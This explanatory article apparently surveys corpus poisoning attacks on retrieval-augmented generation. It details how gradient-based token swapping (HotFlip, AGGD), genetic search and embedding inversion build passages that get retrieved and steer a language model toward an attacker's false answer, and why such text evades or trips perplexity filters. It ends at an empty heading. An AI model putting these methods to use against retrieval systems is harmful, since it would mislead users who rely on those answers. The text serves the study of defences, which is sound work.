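# Unnatural wording in poisoning attacks on retrieval-augmented generation, and whether text written by language models removes it

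## What a poisoned passage must do in a retrieval-augmented system

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages that a search component fetches from a document collection. A team at Facebook AI Research introduced the technique in 2020. It gives the model recent or private material that its training data lacked, and it reduces hallucination (answers that read plausibly but are false). Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity AI all use some form of it.

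The technique also creates a new point of attack, because anyone who can add a passage to the collection may be able to change the model's answer. Researchers use the term corpus poisoning for adding passages to change what the system retrieves or answers, without altering any model.

### One question through the system

In an invented example, a user asks what year the lighthouse at Port Ellery opened to visitors. The unpoisoned documents give 1974, but an attacker wants the system to answer 1991.

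The work starts before anyone asks anything. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe the usual preparation. Software cuts the documents into chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. When the question arrives, the system turns it into a vector as well and looks for the nearest passages. A model that ranks passages in this way is a dense retriever. Its score for a question $q$ and a passage $p$ is

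$$s(q,p) = \mathrm{sim}(f_Q(q), f_P(p)),$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_P$ are the encoders for questions and passages (sometimes one and the same model).

Two common measures of similarity are the dot product and cosine similarity. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so only their directions count. The choice can reverse a ranking, because under the dot product a passage can gain rank by having a longer vector. For a question at (1, 1), a passage at (6, 0) has a dot product of 6 and ranks higher than a passage at (2, 1), which has a dot product of 3. Under cosine similarity, the passage at (2, 1) ranks higher, with about 0.95 against 0.71.

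The retriever passes on only the k highest-ranked passages, the top-k, so no other passage in the collection can affect the answer, however relevant it is. Some systems first run a reranker, a slower model that compares the question with each candidate more closely. The language model then receives the question and the top-k passages and writes its answer. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses a typical test setup in which a retriever called Contriever picks five texts by cosine similarity and the system gives them to GPT-4o-mini, followed by the question. For Port Ellery, the model would receive five short texts about the lighthouse, find 1974 in some of them, and answer 1974.

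### Who can add a passage

Many collections take in text from strangers. Wikipedia and Reddit let almost anyone write, and *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the first corpus poisoning attack on dense retrievers, considered the threat realistic for such open platforms. Anyone who can put up a website or post a fake news story can add to a collection built from crawled web pages. A private company collection is harder to reach, but an insider can still add to it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Its attack needed far less access than that, since the standard test added only five passages per target question to a collection of 2,681,468, or about two in a million.

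Corpus poisoning differs from poisoning a training set, where the attacker alters the examples from which a model learns and the damage stays in the model's parameters. Poisoning the training set is hard when the system's operator uses a model that Meta or Google released. Corpus poisoning works against a finished model, starting when the system indexes the new passage and ending when somebody deletes it. The terminology is inconsistent. Mu and colleagues classify corpus attacks as "data poisoning", the usual name for attacks on training sets, while stressing that corpus attacks need no access to the model's weights.

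### Getting retrieved and getting believed

Zou and colleagues named two conditions that a poisoned passage must meet. The retrieval condition is that the passage must reach the top-k for the target question, which in practice means scoring higher than the weakest clean passage that would otherwise have made the list. The generation condition is that the passage, once retrieved, must lead the language model to the attacker's answer.

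A convenient way to test the generation condition is to give the model only the poisoned passage and see whether it produces the attacker's answer. *ToxicRAG* (2026) validates its passages this way. The real task is harder because, as Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024) point out in *Adversarial Decoding*, the model in a running system also reads clean documents that the attacker doesn't control. A passage that produces the attacker's answer on its own may well fail to do so alongside four others that all give 1974.

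The Port Ellery question shows how a passage can meet one condition without meeting the other. Suppose the attacker adds a passage that repeats the question word for word. Its vector will lie very close to the question's, so it will probably rank at or near the top. But it contains no year, so the model will take its answer from the other passages. Now suppose the attacker instead adds a persuasive account of the lighthouse's restoration, with details of the lamp room, the council's budget, and an opening ceremony in 1991. A model that received this passage might answer 1991. But most of the text is about repairs and money, so its vector may lie further from the question's than those of five genuine passages about visits to the lighthouse. If those passages outrank it, the model never receives the false date.

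Zou and colleagues tested both extremes on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers from Wikipedia. They added five passages per question and retrieved five. Bare copies of the question filled all of the top five places but produced the attacker's answer for only 3% of questions. False statements without the question filled 48% of the places on average and produced the attacker's answer for 69% of questions, so evidently the model can go wrong without seeing five bad passages. On another question set, HotpotQA, the false statements filled 99% of the places and produced the attacker's answer every time. The conflict therefore arises in some cases but not others, depending on the questions and on what else the collection holds.

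### Two success rates with one name

There are therefore two quantities to measure. The retrieval success rate is the share of queries for which a poisoned passage reaches the top-k. The answer success rate is the share of target queries that the system answers as the attacker wants. Papers use "attack success rate" for both, so comparing their headline figures can be badly misleading.

Zhong and colleagues measure success by retrieval, counting a query as a success if at least one poisoned passage appears among the top results. Zou and colleagues measure it by whether the system gives the attacker's answer, and so does *InceptionRAG* (2026). The two measures can give very different results for the same attack. When Zou and colleagues ran the attack of Zhong and colleagues in their own test, its passages took 99% of the top-five places on Natural Questions, but the attacker's answer appeared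 for only 1% of the questions. The attack was never meant to change answers, so the 1% rate does not show that it failed at its intended goal.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, report both parts and multiply them:

$$\text{overall success} = \text{success at retrieval} \times \text{success at generation, given retrieval}.$$

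If a passage reaches the top-k for 90% of queries and sways the model in 60% of those cases, the attack succeeds on 54% of queries overall. The formula assumes that the system never gives the attacker's answer without the attack. If it does so for some queries, a naive count of successful attacks includes mistakes the model would have made anyway. The 2025 benchmark avoids this by using only queries for which the unattacked system does not give the attacker's answer.

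Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the response contains the attacker's answer as a string. *InceptionRAG* does the same but also accepts paraphrases. Under the string rule, a response that mentioned that answer only to reject it would count as a success. *InceptionRAG* also reports a "bypass rate", which is the share of attacks successful without defences that still produce the attacker's answer with defences switched on. An answer success rate of 80% and a bypass rate of 50% would therefore mean that 40% of all attacks succeed against the defended system.

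### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker can read the parameters of the model under attack, while a black-box attacker cannot. A RAG system contains at least two models, so readers need to know which model each label describes.

Zou and colleagues use "white-box" and "black-box" to describe access to the retriever alone. Their white-box attacker has the retriever's parameters. Their black-box attacker doesn't, and cannot query the retriever either. Neither attacker has access to the system's language model. Zhang and colleagues also claim to need only black-box access to the retriever, but they mean something less strict, because their method repeatedly submits candidate texts to the encoder and reads the similarities. Song and colleagues apply "black-box" to the whole system. Their attacker sees the final answer and the list of retrieved documents, but not the order in which the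 retriever ranked them.

The sources also disagree about how realistic white-box access is. Song and colleagues consider it rare in practice. Zou and colleagues argue, in effect, that it is realistic because many systems, such as NVIDIA's ChatRTX, use retrievers that anyone can download. Both can be right, because Song and colleagues mean access to the whole system, and a company can keep its language model closed while running a public retriever. Access to the retriever matters most for the wording of poisoned passages, because an attacker who has the retriever's parameters can calculate which change of token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to raise a passage's similarity to the question.

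### Putting a number on unnatural wording

Passages tuned in that way tend to read strangely, and the standard measure of strangeness is perplexity. A language model gives each token in a text a probability in light of the tokens before it. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines perplexity as the exponential of the mean negative log-probability per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

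*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calculates perplexity in an equivalent way, by multiplying the probabilities, inverting the product, and taking the Nth root. A low value means the wording is predictable. If a model assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of three words at every step, the perplexity is exactly 3.

Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the text's perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. Replacing the last token with one that has a probability of 0.0001 lowers the product to 0.00000625. The inverse of that is 160,000, and its fourth root is 20, so one unlikely token raises the perplexity about sevenfold.

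One such replacement raises the perplexity less in a longer text. In a text of fifty tokens with the same mix of probabilities, the perplexity would rise only from about 2.8 to about 3.3. A long passage can therefore contain a single strange word without having noticeably high perplexity, but not if most of its words are strange.

Perplexity depends on the text, the model that scores it and the scoring procedure. Jurafsky and Martin score the same newspaper text with three simple models and get 962, 170 and 109. Hugging Face scores a standard test set with one version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and gets 19.44 or 16.44 depending on how much preceding text the model sees at each step. How a model splits text into tokens also changes the result. A cut-off that works in one experiment may therefore not work in another.

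### Measuring a detector

A perplexity filter flags every passage whose perplexity is above a threshold. Its miss rate is the share of poisoned passages it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean passages it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives, so either rate means little without the other. In a large collection, even a low false-positive rate removes many clean passages. A rate of 1% on the 2.7 million passages of Natural Questions would remove about 27,000.

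AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned passage as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

AUROC can fall below 0.5. *ADMIT* (2025), which presents an attack on fact-checking systems that use retrieval, tested a perplexity filter on 100 poisoned passages mixed with 900 clean ones and reported an AUROC of 0.23, meaning that a clean passage usually looked more suspicious than a poisoned one. The filter flagged over 60% of the clean passages and missed over 80% of the poisoned ones, so it raised more than 540 false alarms and caught fewer than 20 poisoned passages. These figures show how the three measures fit together, but they are weak evidence about perplexity itself because it is unclear what produced the scores. The only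 tool *ADMIT* names for the calculation is a tokeniser, which splits text into tokens but does not assign them probabilities.

### The argument from natural text

The case for expecting trouble from passages written by language models has four steps:

1. Early poisoned passages were unnatural text.
2. Unnatural text is easy to filter.
3. Language models write natural text.
4. Therefore their passages escape the filters and still work.

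There is good evidence for the first two. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-2 could separate their poisoned passages from Wikipedia text almost perfectly, and they warned that later attackers might avoid detection by building natural language into the attack. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) likewise describes passages from HotFlip, the token-swapping method behind their attack, as extremely disorganised and easy to detect by perplexity. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a later shift, much like the one Zhong and colleagues warned of, toward fluent passages that retrievers rank highly across many queries.

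The conclusion does not follow from these premises. Even if unnatural text is easy to filter, natural text may be easy to filter too, because a filter can check for something other than odd wording. "Natural" is also ambiguous. It can mean low perplexity, or it can mean readable, in the sense that a person or a language model acting as judge finds that the text makes sense. Zhang and colleagues argue that a text can have one without the other. To "still work", a fluent passage must also meet both the retrieval condition and the generation condition, usually with unpoisoned passages beside it in the top-k, and its fluency does not guarantee that it will meet either.

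## Why token-by-token optimisation produces unnatural text

The first corpus poisoning attack on dense retrievers was based on a method for fooling text classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories such as sports and business news. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) looks for small changes to a text that make a classifier choose the wrong category. Testing every possible change is slow because each one requires another run of the classifier. HotFlip needs only one run forwards and one backwards. The backward run computes the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the classifier's error would respond to a small change in each part of the input. The attacker uses the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible swap at once, then makes the most promising one.

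In its original use, HotFlip produced readable text. Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly swapped single characters, and they typically needed to change only about 4% of a text. Crowd workers who sorted news stories by topic had a median accuracy of 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered versions, so the stories were still easy to understand. Swapping whole words was harder because one swap can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The team therefore allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they left function words such as "the" alone. Under these rules, the attack worked on only 41 sentences from film reviews, 2% of those the classifier had sorted correctly.

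An attack on a retriever does not need such rules, because a poisoned passage is new text with no original meaning to preserve. Zhong and colleagues let their search put any token in any position.

### What the search maximises

Their attacker has a sample of questions $Q$ and looks for the passage $a$ with the highest average similarity to them:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \; \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} f_Q(q)^{\top} f_P(a).$$

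The similarity here is the dot product. The search starts from a random passage in the collection and works on a fixed length of 50 tokens. At each step it picks one position at random and computes the gradient of the average similarity for a batch of 64 questions. It uses the gradient to shortlist 100 replacement tokens, measures the actual similarity with each one in place, and keeps the best. Over 5,000 steps, each position comes up about 100 times on average, so the search has many chances to replace the whole starting passage.

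The shortlist rests on a first-order estimate, which treats the similarity as if it changed along a straight line. Write $S(a)$ for the average similarity, $e_t$ for the embedding of the current token, $e_{t'}$ for the embedding of a candidate, and $g$ for the gradient at that position. Then

$$S(a') \approx S(a) + (e_{t'} - e_t)^{\top} g.$$

The terms $S(a)$ and $e_t^{\top} g$ are the same for every candidate, so the attacker can rank candidates using only $e_{t'}^{\top} g$, the dot product of the candidate's embedding and the gradient. A single matrix multiplication computes this for the whole vocabulary.

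Here is one step with invented numbers. The embeddings have two entries instead of the usual several hundred, and the gradient is (0.6, −0.2).

| Candidate | Embedding | Embedding times gradient |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.06 − 0.06 = 0.00 |
| "museum" | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28 |
| a word fragment | (0.9, −0.4) | 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62 |

The optimiser chooses a word fragment over "museum" if the fragment scores higher, even when the gap in the passage lies between "the old" and "opens at nine", where "museum" would have made a sentence. The neighbouring words affect the gradient only through their effect on the similarity to the questions, and no term in the formula measures whether the result is natural language.

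The estimate is also rough. In a test reported in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024), the swap ranked first by the gradient was the best one only 9% of the time, and the best swap was in the top ten 58% of the time. The attacker therefore measures the actual similarity each shortlisted token produces before choosing one. This corrects errors in the estimate but doesn't make the wording more natural, because it still measures only similarity.

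A single passage can't lie close to every question, so Zhong and colleagues first group the question vectors with k-means, which places each vector in the group whose average is nearest. They then build one passage for each group. Against Contriever on Natural Questions, one passage reached the top 20 for 84.2% of test questions that the attacker had not seen, ten passages for 98.1%, and fifty for 99.4%. DPR, a retriever trained on matched questions and passages, was much harder to attack, and fifty passages reached the top 20 for only 18.8% of questions. The passages do contain some words related to their group's topic. One built for basketball questions included words connected with a team and a player, scattered among unrelated words.

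### The gradient or the objective?

In the toy step, the gradient gave the fragment its high score, so the gradient may be the cause of the unnatural wording. If so, an attack without gradients should produce more natural text.

Su and colleagues ran such an attack as a baseline. At each step it drew 150 tokens at random from the vocabulary, tried them all, and kept the best. One resulting passage reached the top 20 for 80.24% of Natural Questions queries against Contriever, compared with 91.08% for HotFlip. In a separate comparison, the random search needed 900 candidates per step to match what HotFlip achieved with 30. So the gradient greatly reduces the number of candidates an attacker has to test, but swapping tokens can still be effective without it. Picking the best of 150 random tokens gives grammar no more weight than picking the best of 100 tokens from a gradient.

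*Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test because it measures the wording. Its attack, DIGA, is a genetic algorithm that starts with a population of 100 candidate passages. Over 200 generations, it retains the best passages, splices pairs together, and replaces tokens that seem unimportant. It scores each passage by its cosine similarity to the average question in a group, without using a gradient. DIGA's passages still had high perplexity under GPT-2, though lower than HotFlip's.

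Searching without gradients therefore still produces unnatural text, but the choice of search method does seem to affect how unnatural it is. Wang and colleagues think HotFlip introduces more unusual tokens than DIGA. This is plausible because DIGA draws its starting tokens from the document collection and favours words that are distinctive there, whereas HotFlip can pick any fragment in the vocabulary. However, to save time the team ran HotFlip for 500 steps instead of 5,000 and shortlisted 50 tokens instead of 100, so a full run might have produced different wording.

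A third piece of evidence comes from BM25, an older ranking formula that uses no embeddings. It scores a passage by the query words it contains, regardless of their order, and gives rare words more weight. When Zhong and colleagues built passages to maximise BM25 similarity to each group of questions, the result was one word repeated, such as fifty copies of "what". They added fifty of these passages to the collection, and no test question retrieved any of them. The likely reason is that many questions contain "what", so repeating it raises the average score across a group, but for any one question a genuine passage containing its rarer words scores higher.

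The BM25 result suggests that the objective, rather than the gradients of a neural retriever, makes the text strange. A search that maximises a score will favour whatever raises it, and different scores lead to different kinds of nonsense, such as repetition for BM25 and a jumble of words for a dense retriever.

### Why a dense retriever's score permits a jumble

Wang and colleagues give two reasons, illustrated with example sentences. First, shuffling the words of a sentence, or even reversing them, hardly changed its similarity score. Second, some words affected the score far more than others. Deleting "animal" or "fastest" from "Which animal is the fastest?" lowered it sharply, while deleting "is" or "the" had only a minor effect. English grammar depends heavily on word order and on small words like these. If neither affects the score much, a search with 50 places to fill will tend to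 fill them with content words, without regard to their order.

Fluent passages are also a tiny fraction of those a search could produce. Su and colleagues calculate that a passage of 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,500 can take about $10^{135}$ forms. If fluent text has a perplexity of 20, which corresponds to about 20 equally likely choices at each step, then $20^{30}$, or about $10^{39}$, of these passages would be fluent. By this rough estimate, only about one in $10^{96}$ possible passages is fluent, so a search that does not select for fluency will practically never end on one by chance.

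With some retrievers, the score may encourage strange text as well as permit it, because the dot product favours passages with long vectors. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, measured vector lengths on ArguAna, a collection of arguments. With Contriever, the average vector length was 1.69 for ordinary passages and 8.51 for poisoned ones, so at the same angle to the question a poisoned passage would score about five times as high. Genuine text in that collection did not produce vectors nearly as long, so a search that rewards length moves the passage away from genuine text.

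Vector length can't be the whole explanation, though. With Dragon+, a more recent retriever, the poisoned passages' vectors were only about 8% longer than those of ordinary passages (70.87 against 65.65). DIGA's search used cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on vector length, and its passages still had high perplexity.

### Does it help to start from real text?

The search begins with a genuine passage, but it does nearly as well without natural starting text. Zhong and colleagues tried starting from 50 mask tokens, which are placeholders for missing words. With ten passages against Contriever on Natural Questions, the retrieval success rate fell only from 98.1% to 95.8%.

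The starting point mattered more for DIGA. On NFCorpus, a small medical collection, passages initialised with distinctive words had a retrieval success rate of 44.3%, against 15.4% for those initialised with random words. However, the distinctive words were no closer to forming a sentence than the random ones.

An attack that starts from natural text loses little retrieval success if the search can overwrite that text, but much more if the text must stay in place. In another experiment, Zhong and colleagues opened each passage with a fixed sentence of misinformation and let the search change only the tokens after it. Retrieval success fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage, and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten.

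Having fewer tokens to optimise probably explains little of the loss. When the same team varied the length of freely optimised passages, 20 tokens worked as well as 50 (81.6% against 80.9%), although they ran that test on a different version of Contriever. It seems more likely that the fixed sentence pulled the passage's vector in the wrong direction, since it had nothing to do with the questions. The experiment shows that fixed text can cause a large loss, but a readable sentence about the right topic might cause a much smaller one.

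### Better searches for the same objective

HotFlip picks a position at random, and if no candidate token there raises the similarity, it may pick the same position again and repeat the work. Su and colleagues later improved the search with approximate greedy gradient descent (AGGD), which considers every position at each step. With 30 positions and room to test 150 candidates, AGGD tries the five most promising tokens for each position and makes the best single swap. If no swap raises the similarity, it tries the next five.

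This produced much better candidates for the same number of trials. When the team compared the shortlists of AGGD, HotFlip and the random search, AGGD's contained the best candidate more than 85% of the time and HotFlip's less than 13%. How much that helped depended on the retriever:

| Retriever and question set | HotFlip | AGGD |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever, Natural Questions | 91.08% | 92.50% |
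| Contriever, MS MARCO | 83.72% | 85.47% |
| ANCE, Natural Questions | 65.68% | 80.92% |
| ANCE, MS MARCO | 76.16% | 93.60% |
| DPR, Natural Questions | 2.03% | 2.19% |
| DPR, MS MARCO | 5.81% | 5.23% |

The figures are top-20 retrieval success rates for one passage, and the DPR version was trained on Natural Questions. Su and colleagues tested on a random sample of 10,000 passages, where a poisoned passage has far fewer competitors than in the full collection of 2.7 million. Their figures are therefore not comparable with those of Zhong and colleagues, who reported 1.0% for HotFlip against ANCE on Natural Questions with one passage.

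AGGD did not make the wording more natural. Su and colleagues acknowledge that its output often lacks coherence and would be easy to detect and filter. They suggest adding a constraint to make the passages meaningful, but accept that this might lower the attack's success rate.

The reproduction by Li and colleagues made HotFlip faster. On their hardware, the original code took about four hours to build one 50-token passage, and their version took 15 minutes. They compare the passage with the average of the question vectors in a batch, instead of with each question in turn. Because the dot product is linear, the two calculations give the same average similarity:

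$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{\top} p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right)^{\top} p.$$

When the attacker added several passages, the faster version's success rates were close to or above those of the original code. With ten passages against Contriever on Natural Questions, the faster version reached 96.9%, compared with 97.2% when the original code was rerun and 98.1% as originally reported. Results for a single passage varied much more between runs, averaging 73.1% with a standard deviation of 19.9 points. With fifty passages against ANCE, the faster version reached 43.4% and the original code 34.5%.

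Li and colleagues also got a very different result for the version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO. Zhong and colleagues had reported 0.5% with one passage on Natural Questions, but when Li and colleagues ran Zhong and colleagues' code, they got 48.4%. Li and colleagues suspect a typing error in the original and had received no reply to their query. The low figure is therefore poor evidence that this retriever is robust.

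The faster attack has the same objective, and its published samples are, unsurprisingly, still strings of unconnected words. One includes markers that the retriever's software uses to show where a text begins and ends, which a human writer would have no reason to type.

### Searching among vectors

*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* changed the method more deeply, with an attack that never swaps individual tokens. The attack starts from a target document, such as one that already ranks first for some question, and tries to find different words that give nearly the same vector. The attacker doesn't need to know the question.

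Two models do the work. The first is a reconstruction model, which the researchers trained on MS MARCO to turn the retriever's embeddings back into text. It recovered about 99% of the tokens in documents from Natural Questions. The second is a small perturbation model that the attack trains afresh for each target. It shifts the document's token embeddings to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{distance}} - \min(L_{\text{difference}}, 5).$$

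The first term is the squared distance between the old and new embeddings. The second grows as the reconstructed tokens differ more from the original ones, and its cap of 5 keeps the attack from favouring different wording without limit. The reconstruction model then converts the shifted embeddings into a new document.

The researchers compared the continuous-space attack with a fast version of HotFlip that aimed at the same kind of target. The retriever was SimLM, and a small Llama model calculated the perplexity. Each pair of figures gives HotFlip's result first.

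| Question set | Top-10 retrieval success | Perplexity | Seconds per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC DL 19 | 68.2% / 43.4% | 6,033 / 189 | 512 / 120 |
| TREC DL 20 | 61.7% / 50.0% | 6,391 / 166 | 450 / 116 |
| Natural Questions | 77.3% / 49.0% | 8,022 / 231 | 588 / 128 |
| Quora | 52.7% / 32.0% | 59,469 / 462 | 137 / 97 |
| FiQA | 58.0% / 37.0% | 6,072 / 159 | 770 / 139 |
| Touché-2020 | 44.9% / 42.2% | 14,038 / 522 | 231 / 102 |

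The perplexities fell by a factor of more than 26 on every set, and the new attack was faster on all of them. The researchers describe the two methods as comparable in effectiveness. That is fair for the top 50, where the new attack did better on four sets out of six, but in the top 10 it did worse on all six. The top 10 results are more relevant to a RAG system that gives its language model only five or ten passages, and there the more predictable wording came with a lower chance of retrieval. The comparison can't show that the wording caused the loss, because the two attacks also search quite differently.

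The new documents are still unreadable. The researchers call them "nonsensical" and count this as a success, because their imagined attacker wants people to open a top-ranked document and find it useless. The attack therefore deliberately moves away from the target's meaning. The experiment shows that perplexity can fall enormously while a text remains meaningless. It doesn't show that a search among vectors can only produce nonsense, because this search wasn't designed to produce meaningful text.

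The researchers attribute the improvement to the reconstruction model, which chooses each token using an embedding of the whole document. Wang and colleagues similarly found that Vec2Text, another system trained to turn embeddings back into text, produced passages with the lowest perplexity of the three methods they compared. In both cases the more predictable wording came from a model that had learned to produce text, a component that neither AGGD nor the faster HotFlip has.

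### Adding the language model's answer to the objective

All of these attacks target the retrieval condition. A white-box attacker can also meet the generation condition by swapping tokens, using gradients from the language model that writes the answer. That model has learned from large amounts of natural text, so one might expect its gradients to improve the wording.

It generally won't, because the attacker uses the model to score something else. The attacker picks a desired response $y$ and searches for a passage $a$ that maximises

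$$\log p(y \mid q, a) = \sum_{j} \log p(y_j \mid q, a, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}),$$

where $q$ is the question and the model may also receive other passages. This is the probability of the response once the passage is there. The probability of the passage itself, $\log p(a)$, does not appear. If a meaningless string of tokens happens to make the response more likely, the search will prefer it to a clear sentence that does so less well.

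*Phantom* (Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) divides the passage into parts and optimises one for the retriever and another for the language model. Both parts are liable to read as gibberish, because the objective guiding the token swaps leaves out fluency. *Joint-GCG* (2025) combines the gradients of the two models so that a single set of swaps can promote both retrieval and the attacker's answer, but its objective also leaves out fluency.

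The obvious remedy is to add fluency to the score:

$$\text{score}(a) = S(a) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\log p(a),$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $\lambda$ sets how much similarity the attacker will give up for more predictable wording. This is easy to write down and awkward to optimise, because the retriever and the language model usually divide text into different tokens. Retrievers based on BERT, a language model from 2018, have a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, and the model that writes the answer has its own list.

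Suppose the retriever treats "lighthouse" as one token and the language model treats it as "light" followed by "house". Putting the word into a passage is then one swap for the retriever, but for the language model it may mean replacing one token with two, which shifts every later token by one place. Capital letters can also cause mismatches. Many BERT-based retrievers convert text to lower case, so "Port" and "port" become the same token, while a language model commonly distinguishes them. Each gradient scores swaps in its own model's vocabulary, so the attacker can't directly add the two scores for a candidate. *Joint-GCG* therefore maps one vocabulary onto the other before combining the gradients.

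An attacker could avoid the mapping by turning each shortlisted candidate back into ordinary text and computing its probability with a language model. With 100 candidates at each of 5,000 steps, this requires scoring 500,000 versions of a single passage. The method also helps only if the shortlist contains a suitable word. In the toy step, "museum" scores 0.34 below the fragment, so a fluency term that favoured "museum" by more than 0.34 would reverse the result. But if the retriever's gradient had left "museum" off the shortlist, no value of $\lambda$ could make the attack choose it. Attacks that use a language model to propose the candidates avoid this problem.

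## Where optimised passages generalise and where they fail

Papers that introduce new attacks often say that the earlier ones generalise poorly. *Confundo* (2026) makes the charge directly, partly because most attacks assume that the user will type the exact question the attacker prepared for. *CPA-RAG* (2025) complains that white-box methods scale poorly. For passages built by swapping tokens, the charge could mean any of four things:

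- The passages work only for the questions or subjects the attacker optimised them for.
- They work only on the retriever the attacker optimised them against.
- They reach the top-k but don't change the answer.
- They stop working when software cuts up the document or the user rewords the question.

The first claim is plainly false for Contriever, while the second has held in nearly every test.

### Unseen questions and subjects

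Zhong and colleagues measured the 84.2% success rate of one passage against Contriever on Natural Questions queries that the attacker had not used. On MS MARCO, a set of web search queries, the rate was 75.2%. They then added fifty passages optimised on Natural Questions, unchanged, to collections on other subjects. The middle column below gives the top-20 retrieval success rates.

| Collection | All fifty passages | One passage per question |
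|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 99.4% | 93.9% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 100.0% | 97.3% |
| FiQA (finance) | 94.1% | 74.5% |
| TREC-COVID (medicine) | 90.0% | 68.0% |
| SCIDOCS (scientific papers) | 76.1% | 25.2% |
| ArguAna (arguments) | 69.6% | 23.5% |

The last column comes from a check on whether the test questions simply resembled the training questions. For each test question, the team found the most similar training question and added only the passage that scored highest for that training question. If resemblance fully explained the results, this one passage should have done about as well as all fifty. It nearly did on HotpotQA but not on SCIDOCS, where for about half of the questions the only optimised passages retrieved were ones this method would not have picked.

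An optimised passage can generalise only if it scores well for almost any question, and on Contriever this probably happens because the dot product favours long vectors. When Zhong and colleagues capped the length of every passage's vector at 1.75, the attack's success on Natural Questions fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while top-20 accuracy for ordinary retrieval fell only from 56.7% to 53.4%. An attacker who optimised against the capped score might do better than 0.6%, but the original passages evidently succeeded mostly because of this feature of Contriever's scoring.

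In their 2025 reproduction, Li and colleagues gave the attacker no questions. The attacker grouped the passages already in the collection and optimised each new passage to lie close to the average of a group. Adding passages equal to 0.01% of the collection, about one for ArguAna and six for FiQA, gave a retrieval success rate above 80% against both versions of Contriever. The attack had little effect on DPR or Dragon+.

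Retrievers trained on matched questions and passages were harder to attack. One passage reached the top 20 for 0.0% of Natural Questions queries on DPR and 1.0% on ANCE. Zhong and colleagues needed 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, to get past 50% on every retriever they tested.

The low figures for one passage seem to reflect narrow coverage more than a failure to generalise from the attacker's own questions to new ones. Adding more passages improved results on held-out questions, which would not have happened if each passage worked only on its training questions. Each passage probably covers a small group of similar questions, including new ones, and for DPR these groups are so small that the attacker needs hundreds of passages.

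### Newer retrievers

Most of these retrievers are several years old. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) ran the faster HotFlip attack on seven newer ones, with Contriever for comparison, in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*. Six of the seven are built from large language models, and the other, BGE-M3, is a smaller encoder. The attacker had full access to each retriever and added fifty passages of 50 tokens each. The figures are top-20 success rates on held-out questions, averaged over five runs.

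| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Contriever is clearly an outlier, and conclusions drawn from it alone overstate how widely optimised passages succeed. But the other rows report results on a demanding task, in which fifty passages must cover every subject that users might ask about. They also come from a single search method, HotFlip, and a better one might find passages that it missed.

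Attacks with a narrower aim have done much better on current models. *TROPT* (2026) describes an attack that added ten passages, aimed at queries about Harry Potter, to the more than 8 million in the MS MARCO collection. It achieved success rates of 72% to 76% on two retrievers, E5-base-v2 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The attack optimised cosine similarity for both, so long vectors can't explain the result. OpenAI's model is available only through an interface that returns embeddings but not gradients, so the attack on it used random search.

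*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) likewise found that larger, newer and commercial embedding models gave no protection against its optimised prefixes. It tested models ranging from Contriever and a small GTE model to commercial ones from Voyage and OpenAI, and its search could call the embedding model up to 150,000 times. A determined attacker can therefore still get a passage retrieved for a chosen query or subject on a modern retriever. On Contriever, a handful of passages were retrieved for most questions, but the evidence doesn't support extending that result to every retriever.

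### Other retrievers

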